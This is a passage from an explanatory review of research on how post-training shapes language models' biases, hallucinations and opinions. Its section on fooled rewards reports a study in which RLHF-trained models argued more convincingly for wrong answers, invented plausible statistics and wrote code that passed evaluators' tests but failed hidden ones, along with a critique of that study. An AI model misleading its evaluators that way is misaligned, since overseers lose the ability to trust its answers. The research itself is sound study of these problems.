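Several things could explain Qwen's shift. Its SFT examples or its raters may have favoured China, Alibaba may have a policy on how its models discuss the country, or the company may have trained the model to comply with Chinese law on public chatbots. The law alone can't explain the shift, since the other three Chinese developers are subject to it too and their models ended up near neutral or against China. Bladon and Bent say they can't separate the stages of post-training, or tell a deliberate choice from a side effect of training for something else.

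Ryan and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they knew where the preference data came from. They compared four chat models with their base versions on 245 questions from opinion surveys in seven countries. Llama 2 Chat was trained on human comparisons, and Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr on GPT-4's judgements. In all four models, agreement with Americans rose relative to agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia. Agreement in the base Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points higher with Nigerians than with Americans, while in the chat version it was 3.5 points higher with Americans.

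This shift can therefore occur without human raters in the preference stage. Humans could still be an indirect cause, because GPT-4 may have passed on preferences it learned from its own raters.

A language model may also not adopt the preferences of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues had Starling's reward model score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries was close to the American public's in a 2023 Gallup poll (a rank correlation of 0.85). Yet the Starling language model, which was trained with this reward model, ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on a language model's responses about subjects outside the preference-training data. Raters with a strong national bias might thus have no effect on what a model says about China if none of their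 prompts concerned international politics.

### Gaps that appear as models improve

Post-training can also help some people more than others. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and asked for the secret word. The base models were right 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. One version of SFT raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training changed accuracy much less.

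Post-training made the models more useful to speakers of all three dialects. The gap between dialects was small at the start because the base models nearly always failed, so it is not evidence of fairness. The later, wider gap counts as a rise in bias if one compares the groups with each other, but not if one compares each group with its own starting point.

The models mostly improved in other languages too, although their developers had aimed to build English assistants. In a reading-comprehension test in nine languages, no model got significantly worse in any of them. In a harder test, which required extracting the answer from a passage, the results reflected the languages in the SFT data. About 13% of Tülu 2's data was in languages other than English, apparently by accident, and the model improved in six of the nine. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English, and it got significantly worse in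 six. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, which appeared in only 71 of Tülu 2's examples and none of Zephyr's.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose which of two job applicants to interview, and varied the name and graduation year of one. The tuned versions were better than the base versions at picking applicants whose background fitted the job, but less willing to choose older applicants. The effect of being over 45 instead of under 35 shifted by 3.6 percentage points against the older applicant, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. In Olmo 3, the age bias grew during SFT, the stage that also most improved the choice of applicants.

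The models' choices also became more alike, so the share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. That share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Such agreement matters if many employers screen applicants with similar models, because someone one model rejects will have little chance with the others.

Raters' or SFT writers' attitudes to age could have caused this bias, but the model's better processing of the profiles might also have contributed. Bone and colleagues signalled age by changing only the graduation year, so older applicants may have seemed to have needed more years of work to reach the same achievements. This difference would affect a model's output more often if the model processed profiles more accurately. Older applicants would still be disadvantaged, but changing the raters alone would not fix the problem.

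### Stereotypes that remain out of sight

The word associations behind many stereotypes form early in training and hardly change afterwards. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, 2026) tested saved copies of Olmo 2 from every stage of training by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. In the smallest model, the preference for stereotyped sentences arose within the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

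The test measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability to, not what an assistant would tell a user. That may be why Li and colleagues found a much larger change when they asked models to agree or disagree with stereotypes.

Language models' explicit statements about race have improved. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3's strongest associations included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "passionate".

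Hofmann and colleagues then showed the models tweets in African American Language or in standard English, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. One set of tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The table shows how favourable the top five adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

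| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Shown African American Language | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the small one in the second is not (p = 0.6). The gap between the model's statements about Black people and its judgments of their dialect therefore more than doubled. Hofmann and colleagues describe human feedback as teaching models to hide their racism. They also give a simpler explanation, that people recognize open racism and remove it, while nobody was checking for prejudice against a dialect. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in ways besides human feedback, so this comparison doesn't show that feedback caused the whole change.

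The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. When the only evidence was a short text, the models tested, including older ones trained without human feedback, convicted hypothetical defendants 68.7% of the time overall if the text was in African American Language and 62.1% if it was in standard English.

Newer models still show this prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, rate the same paired tweets on 12 traits. The models tended to rate the African American Language versions as less intelligent and less polite, and the difference grew when they rated both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect also increased the difference, whereas the models in Hofmann and colleagues' study were more positive when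 race was explicit. Both results could be right, because labeling a tweet's dialect is different from asking about Black people in general. Kondapally and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results show that the prejudice remains after post-training, but not whether post-training changed it.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that dialect affected how six models labelled the sentiment of posts. Among posts for which a model gave two dialect versions the same label, it gave the standard English version a different label in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Pretraining may partly explain this. According to research summarized in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, and automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount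 of it.

A model trained to avoid racial bias may show stronger associations when it does not recognize that race is involved. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), post-training reduced explicit racial bias, but in a word-association task, the rate at which the model linked "black" rather than "white" with negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score near 50%. The tuned model apparently interpreted the words as colours, since it gave biased answers less often when the prompt included names that signalled race. The 91.4% rate is therefore an uncertain measure of racial prejudice, but it suggests that the model's ability to avoid biased answers depends on recognizing that race is involved.

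Tam reports a similar result for politics. Artificially activating a feature linked to progressive advocacy made the base Llama write progressive text, while the tuned version kept its balanced tone. In earlier work, however, steering the tuned version along a broader partisan direction had produced partisan text, so post-training had not removed the ability to produce such text.

Openly stated racial stereotypes are the clearest example of a bias that post-training reduces, while prejudice against African American Language mostly becomes harder to see. Bias against older job applicants increases, as does the gap in accuracy between dialects. Where researchers could separate the training stages, most of the increase occurred during SFT. Agreement with American opinion also rises, whether or not the preference stage uses human raters. Models' political left lean becomes more consistent on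 questionnaires, but at least in Olmo 3 it was present before any rater or SFT example could have affected it.

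## Experiments that change the accuracy of the feedback

Researchers can test whether inaccurate feedback causes hallucination by training a model with different rewards or labels and then counting its false statements. In most of these experiments, the more accurate feedback came from a program or another language model, so the results show what accurate feedback can achieve but not whether human raters could supply it.

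### Rewards that can be fooled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on imperfect judgements makes wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem.

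The researchers applied reinforcement learning with three rewards to two 7-billion-parameter models that had been through SFT. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the third reward went to programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

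People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer was produced before or after the training. The 35 evaluators in the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

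| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Guessing would give 50% wrong verdicts, and the reading evaluators started out not much better than that and in one case ended up worse. They used the full three minutes both times, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort is an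 unlikely cause.

The trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one, so the evaluator caught the error.

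Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with accurate rewards, using the answer key for the reading task and the full set of tests for programming. On 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people accepted increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

The programming task is more informative than the reading task because both of its rewards came from running tests and differed only in the number of tests. In the reading task, the accurate reward counted only the model's choice of answer and ignored its argument. Evaluators often marked themselves unsure, and the model may have misled them less because it was not rewarded for persuasion, rather than because the reward was more accurate.

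### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the reading experiment and found two serious problems in its code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the language model. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as insufficient to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could not check answers against it, and the training could reward almost nothing except a more persuasive argument. In the rerun, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

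The critics then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again left out part of the passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from the full passages. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They had set out to explain that decline and attribute it entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or its prompts also contributed. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and because they did not repeat the human evaluation, it is unclear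 whether its wrong answers became more convincing.

The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

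The forum version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that the flawed rewards were deliberate and that many companies without the largest computing budgets also shorten texts in training. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The critics object that the paper mentioned neither choice, and that the human judges in the study it imitated had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

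The original paper describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline, but its critics are more convincing about the reading task. The result still shows what can happen when feedback contains almost no information about truth. The model trained with the accurate reward misled people much less on the same task, presumably with the same shortened passages, so the missing text probably would not have made the model misleading without a reward for persuasion. The programming result is better evidence about ordinary training, although its reward came from two simple tests rather than raters.

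### Ranking answers by their share of true claims

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) rewarded accuracy directly instead of testing the effects of an inaccurate reward. They had a small model, Llama 1, write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They then used FActScore, the claim-by-claim method described earlier, to estimate the share of claims in each answer that Wikipedia supported. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they used the one with the higher share as the preferred answer for DPO.

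A second version scored claims without a reference text by turning each one into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and asking the base version of Llama 1 twenty times. If 18 of the 20 replies were "cello", the claim scored 0.9. The answer with the higher average score became the preferred one.

The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer for versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The answers are about people and medical conditions not used in training.

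| Version | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version, trained with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO on Wikipedia rankings | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO on confidence rankings | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with SFT alone, training on the Wikipedia rankings reduced false claims by more than half in biographies and by about half in medical answers. True claims increased, so shorter answers can't explain the improvement. Training on the confidence rankings also reduced false claims, but true claims fell slightly too. These rankings contained no outside information about which claims were true, so the model probably learned to leave out details it was unsure of. This works only if the base model tends to be more confident in true claims than in false ones.

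The lead over Meta's chat version is weaker evidence that ordinary human feedback causes errors, because Meta trained that model on a wide range of requests, while Tian and colleagues trained theirs on the two kinds of prompt they tested. A fairer comparison is the chat version before and after further DPO on the Wikipedia rankings. False claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, and true ones rose from 19.0 to 19.9. Medical answers hardly changed, with false claims falling from 5.5 to 5.3. Accurate rankings can therefore reduce the errors that remain after RLHF, but by less than the table suggests.

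The researchers used FActScore both to train the model and to measure the results, so the model might have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To check this, they paid people to compare Llama 1's answers with Wikipedia. These reviewers found that the share of true claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. FActScore showed a similar gain for biographies but a gain of 27 points instead of 18 for medical answers, so it probably overstated the medical improvement.

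The accurate models also wrote simpler, less conversational sentences, and some of their biographies listed correct facts out of chronological order. Raters choosing between whole answers might well have preferred livelier versions with more errors, as in the example of Fleming and Oxford. A developer that wants both truth and good writing has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Pairs with the false claims corrected

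In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on corrected answers instead of ranked ones. GPT-4 listed the false claims in a model's answer and rewrote it, repeating this until it found no false claims or had completed five rounds. The researchers then trained a reward model to score the rewritten answer above the original, and used it for reinforcement learning. They call this RLHF, although GPT-4 supplied all the feedback.

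The researchers applied the method to two small models, Alpaca and Vicuna, and tested them on 1,000 questions from five fields. They also tested Vicuna with web search results but without the extra training. The table shows the share of Vicuna's answers that contained at least one false claim.

| Field | Original | After training on corrections | With web search instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 64.5% | 53.8% | 51.2% |
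| Education | 70.8% | 68.3% | 60.3% |
| Finance | 73.1% | 70.3% | 61.4% |
| Biomedicine | 72.6% | 70.9% | 43.2% |
| Science | 49.5% | 48.5% | 34.8% |

Training helped substantially only with general knowledge. Web search helped in every field, most of all in biomedicine, where training had made little difference. This fits the idea that feedback can teach a model to use or withhold information it already contains but adds few new facts. The reward model may also have contained little biomedical knowledge, because the researchers built it from the model they were training. Such a reward model can learn what GPT-4's corrections look like without learning which claims are true.

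Alpaca's results show how the choice of measure can exaggerate the improvement. In education, the share of its answers with at least one false claim fell from 78.8% to 64.0%, but the average share of false claims within an answer fell only from 28.9% to 26.3%. Li, Chen and colleagues report that answers became more concise after training, and an answer with fewer claims is less likely to contain a false one. In science, the average share of false claims rose slightly, from 13.2% to 13.8%.

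GPT-4 also judged the final answers, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Its judgements matched those of human labellers on 92% to 95% of claims, but the researchers measured this on ChatGPT's answers, not on answers from models trained with GPT-4's feedback.

### Marked corrections by people

Human raters supplied the improved feedback in *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that describe images. An overall ranking gives little information about why one description is better. Suppose an image shows three dogs and no chair. If one description mentions three dogs and a chair, and another mentions only four dogs, raters may disagree about which is better, and neither choice identifies the false words. The preferred description may also be longer or use different vocabulary, and training can reward those features instead of accuracy.

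Yu and colleagues asked raters to rewrite only the false parts of a description. The original and corrected versions formed a preference pair that differed mainly in accuracy. The raters corrected about 1,400 answers, making an average of 2.65 corrections per answer. In training, a modified form of DPO gave the corrected words five times the weight of the rest.

People then checked the models' answers to 146 prompts. The share containing a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The share containing invented or wrongly identified objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the 34.8% relative reduction that the paper headlines.

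To compare the two forms of feedback, the researchers also trained the model on 2,200 overall rankings from another project. About 200 corrected answers reduced hallucination as much as the 2,200 rankings did. This is encouraging for corrections, but the rankings came from different raters and from work on another model. A cleaner test would have the same raters rank and correct the same answers, and compare the results per hour of work, since correcting an answer takes longer than ranking it.

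Other parts of the training explain some of the improvement:

| Version | Any hallucination | Wrong objects | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% | 33.6% | 26.0% |
| SFT on short questions about images, no corrections | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% |
| Full method with ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% |
| Full method | 55.5% | 21.9% | 14.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning on an existing set of human-written answers to short questions produced half of the overall reduction. It didn't reduce errors about objects, so the drop in those errors probably came from the corrections. Giving extra weight to corrected words made little difference, since the gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is only three answers out of 146.

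These raters could find mistakes just by looking at the image. People correcting a biography would have to look up each claim, and they often miss errors when they work unaided. Marked corrections may therefore help less with questions that a model answers from memory, unless raters have time and good sources.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A reward that is accurate about the final answer can still reinforce false statements in the reasoning, as in Atmakuru and Goyal's example of Mount Everest in Arizona. Li and Ng's reward also covers the reasoning. A language model compares each sentence with supplied evidence and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. A correct answer with two supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral would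 receive 1 + ¼ = 1.25.

An average alone would still reinforce the contradicted sentence, because training normally raises or lowers the probability of a whole response. Li and Ng therefore reverse the direction of the update for individual sentences. Training makes a false sentence less likely even when its response did better than others in its group, and makes a true sentence more likely even when its response did worse. The sentence about Arizona would lose probability even though the final answer was right.

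This method reduced hallucination in the experiments, but it needs evidence for each question and a model that can interpret that evidence. Both are much easier to obtain for a factual question with a Wikipedia article than for advice on a personal problem.

### Paying for abstention and honest confidence

None of these rewards specifies what a model should do when it doesn't know the answer. The simplest option is to give abstentions a reward between those for right and wrong answers. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an earlier method, TruthRL, as rewarding correct answers, penalizing wrong ones and treating abstentions as neutral. If the reward and penalty are equal in size, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

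*CalibraRL* adjusts the rewards to the model's confidence and to the difficulty of the question. With c as the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, the rewards are

right answer: 1 − ½(1 − c)²

wrong answer: −1 − ½c²

abstention: q − ½

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives −1.41, and one given with 30% confidence receives −1.05. The value q is the probability, estimated from the model's other attempts at the same question, that the model would be right less than half the time if it answered.

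Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and abstains in two of them. If only one of the six answers is right, q is 0.94 and each abstention receives a reward of 0.44. If five are right, q is 0.06 and each abstention receives −0.44. In the first case, an answer given with 90% confidence has a higher expected reward than an abstention if it is more than 77% likely to be right. In the second case, the threshold is 40%. The training therefore encourages abstention mainly on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

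Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions with supporting documents. Attempted answers were correct more often than with the comparison methods, and the expected calibration error fell by an average of 30.8% across two models. Leng and colleagues had also improved calibration by correcting a reward model's preference for high stated confidence, and Huang and colleagues reduced overconfidence by capping the preference gap in DPO, without changing any labels. How the reward treats confidence therefore matters as well as how accurate the verdicts are.

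The gains come with more unanswered questions. If a model stops answering 300 questions on which it would have been right 30% of the time, users avoid 210 false answers but lose 90 correct ones. Two measures in *CalibraRL* can hide this loss. Precision excludes unanswered questions, and the truthfulness score counts every abstention as a success, so a model that never answered would score 100% on truthfulness. In a preliminary test, Llama 3 8B abstained on some questions that it answered correctly in nearly all of its other attempts. The abstention check that Kalai and colleagues tested had a similar drawback under ordinary scoring. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer.

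### Correct answers that the model could not have known

Even accurate feedback might encourage hallucination if it contains facts that are new to the model. Suppose a rater looks up an obscure botanist and writes a correct SFT answer that gives her birthplace. If the model didn't learn this fact in pretraining, it may memorize the answer, but it may also learn to name a birthplace whenever someone asks for one, even when it has nothing to base the answer on.

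Zhang and colleagues summarize earlier research in which models learned unknown facts more slowly than facts that fitted what they already knew, and learning the unknown facts may have increased hallucination. They also describe R-Tuning, which instead builds SFT examples that teach a model to answer questions within its estimated abilities and to admit uncertainty about the rest.

If unfamiliar facts do cause hallucination, hiring better fact-checkers would not solve the problem, because the answers are already correct. The developer would have to find out what the model knows, for example by asking it the same question several times, and choose the training answers to match. The problem should be smaller when the information is in the prompt. That may be why SFT on short, accurate answers about images reduced hallucination in *RLHF-V*, where the model could find each answer in the picture.

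### Experiments that are still missing

None of these studies changed only how carefully people judged the answers. A direct test would collect two sets of labels for the same answer pairs, one from raters in a hurry and one from raters with more time and a search engine. Researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each set of labels, using the same algorithm and settings, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs would come from how carefully the raters judged.

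Researchers could train a third copy on the careful labels after flipping enough of them at random to match the number of mistakes in the hurried labels. In theory, the hurried labels should do more harm, because hurried raters tend to make the same mistakes as one another, such as trusting a confident tone. A fourth copy, trained on labels from an automatic fact-checker, would show whether careful raters catch anything that a program misses.

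A smaller experiment could help resolve the dispute over Wen and colleagues' reading task. The language model would receive the full passage in every run, and only the reward model's access to it would vary. People would then judge the answers under the original three-minute limit. If wrong answers became more convincing only when the reward model lacked the passage, the cause would be its inability to check the facts. If they became more convincing in both cases, training would be teaching the language model to persuade even when the reward model had the passage.

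## Experiments that change whose opinions are in the training data

Raters can judge every answer carefully and still represent too few points of view. To measure how much this matters, researchers have trained copies of the same model on different people's opinions. In some experiments, a model almost completely adopted one group's opinions, while in others the copies differed by a few percentage points.

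### Mixing the survey answers of two groups

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) controls the mix of opinions most tightly. Using OpinionQA, the set of Pew survey questions described earlier, the researchers compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They reworded half of these questions in 25 ways each for training and held back the other half to test whether a lean toward one group's opinions spreads to new questions.

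Each comparison of two groups used 11 training sets with the same questions but different answers. The share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In SFT, the model imitated the answers. In DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the mix determined how often each group's answer was preferred. In GRPO, the mix determined how often the reward went to the first group's answer instead of the second's. Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both, in either order. All stages before the last used an even mix of the two groups' answers.

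The agreement score measures which group the trained model sides with:

agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

The amplification score measures how much further the agreement score is from 50% than the training mix was. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democrats' answer 82 times, the Republicans' 16 times and a different answer twice. Excluding those two, its agreement with Democrats is 82 ÷ 98 = 84%, so its amplification score is 14 points. The highest possible score for this mix is 30 points, and the average maximum across all the uneven mixes from 10% to 90% is 25.

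The table averages the paper's amplification scores, in percentage points, over the three models and three comparisons.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT alone | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On the questions covered in training, amplification was strongest after SFT alone and on paths ending in DPO, and weakest on paths ending in GRPO. The researchers suggest that GRPO amplifies less because it gets little training signal when all eight answers in a group choose the same option and earn nearly the same reward. DPO makes a model more certain of its answers, so a GRPO stage that follows it gets even less signal.

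A negative score on new questions means that the models' answers leaned towards a group less strongly than the training mix did. The answers still moved towards a group as its share of the training answers grew, mainly between 30% and 70%.

Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, although their answers still followed the mix. Assistants that reason before answering may therefore amplify an imbalance less than the table suggests.

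### How much of the amplification comes from the scoring

The agreement score counts only the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model learns a 70/30 mix perfectly and gives the Democrats' answer a probability of 70% on every question. That answer is always the most probable, so the agreement score is 100% and the amplification score is 30 points. But a user who asked the same question many times would get the Republicans' answer 30% of the time.

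The researchers also calculated a score from the full probabilities, which showed less amplification on all five paths, with the largest drop after SFT alone, but did not eliminate it. This score has a similar weakness because it compares the model with each group's actual answers, and on many questions the groups answered alike. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour a proposal, a model that favours it with a probability of 70% exceeds the Democrats' own level of support, and its agreement score is again 100%. A simpler test would average the probability that the model gives to each group's answer and compare it with the training mix.

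The models' confidence gives some idea of what that test would find. After SFT on an even mix, confidence was below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, as expected if the models had learned both answers. After DPO followed by GRPO, it stayed above 0.85 at every mix. So the path with the lowest amplification produced models that sided firmly with one group on some questions and with the other group on the rest, instead of varying their answers to the same question.

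### Removing a lean, and passing it on

To test whether more balanced data can remove a model's political lean, the researchers started from 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT brought every version to equal agreement with the two parties when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to reach equal agreement.

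Some models never reached equal agreement, whatever the mix in the last stage. With SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, this happened to 4 of 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo. With GRPO before DPO, the counts were 3, 7 and 0. The comparison is slightly unfair to these longer paths, because their models had gone through two rounds of training on the original one-sided mix before the correction, while those on the shorter paths had gone through only one.

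The first stage also affected how firmly a model held its final position, a difference that an ordinary opinion survey would not detect. One test prompted Llama to ignore its earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after the first stage and Democratic after the second switched on 39% of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats, compared with 14% for those that had leaned Democratic from the start.

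A political lean can spread even through data that contain no opinions. The researchers had politically leaning models answer 5,000 mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions or puzzles about what a sentence refers to, and trained smaller models on the answers. With every type of task, the smaller models moved towards the lean of the model that had supplied the answers. Developers who use another company's model to write SFT examples, as K2-Horizon's did, could therefore give their own model a lean without finding any political content in the examples.

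Scores on BBQ and two other tests of social bias did not consistently change with these shifts in opinion, so balancing the political views in the training data would not necessarily reduce stereotyping.

### Separate models for different groups of raters

The survey experiment used each group's most common answer, which makes groups look much more united than they are. If 55% of Democrats favour a proposal, about 55% of the feedback from real Democrats would support it, but in the all-Democratic training set every example does.

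Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected live ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

The groups' ratings differed modestly. The table compares their odds of giving a higher rating, after allowing for country, age and the other characteristics.

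| Quality rated | Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men with women | 0.82 |
| Stereotyping | Men with women | 0.79 |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotional awareness | Black with white raters | 1.44 |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity | Black with white raters | 1.58 |

The first figure, which Ali and colleagues describe as men rating answers "18% less toxic", means only that if 40% of women call an answer toxic, about 35% of men do. Politics and ethnicity were not significantly associated with toxicity ratings, and gender was not significantly associated with ratings of emotional awareness.

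The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini judged the results. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

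These differences are statistically significant, but several features of the design make them hard to interpret:

- GPT-4o-mini decided what counted as emotionally aware. Conservative and Black raters had given the original answers higher ratings for this quality, so they may have had a different idea of it. Models trained on their feedback may have suited them better, and people from each group would have to rate the new answers to find out.
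- All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes after an instruction to reply as a person who believes in patriarchy. The size of the effects may be different for questions about taxes or religion.
- Each person saw only five of the 1,761 answers. The 138 Black raters supplied 690 ratings of each quality, so their models and the white raters' models may have learned from largely different answers.
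- Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training models on two random halves of the same group would show how much of a 3- to 5-point difference is ordinary variation.

### When the handling of ratings matters more than the raters

Ali and colleagues found larger effects when they changed how they processed the ratings. Each figure below is the percentage-point change in toxicity relative to the same models without this training.

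| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −24.2 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −22.5 |
| Every rating, agree or disagree only | −19.8 |
| Average rating for each answer | −22.9 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −15.8 |
| One rating chosen at random for each answer | −14.6 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than using only the most common rating for each answer, which is more than twice the difference between using women's and men's feedback. Some of this may come from the amount of data. There were about three ratings per answer, so keeping them all gave the models more to learn from. Requiring full agreement removed most of the data, because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. The two-point scale also lost data, since it left out neutral ratings.

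The amount of data doesn't explain everything, however, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 1, 4 and 4, a majority vote gives 4 and averaging gives 3, because only averaging takes account of the person who saw little wrong with the answer.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. Their experiment supports keeping information about disagreement when the aim is to reduce toxicity. It doesn't show that the trained models still express minority opinions, because the researchers measured toxicity, not whose opinions the models expressed.

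### Why ordinary preference data barely change opinions

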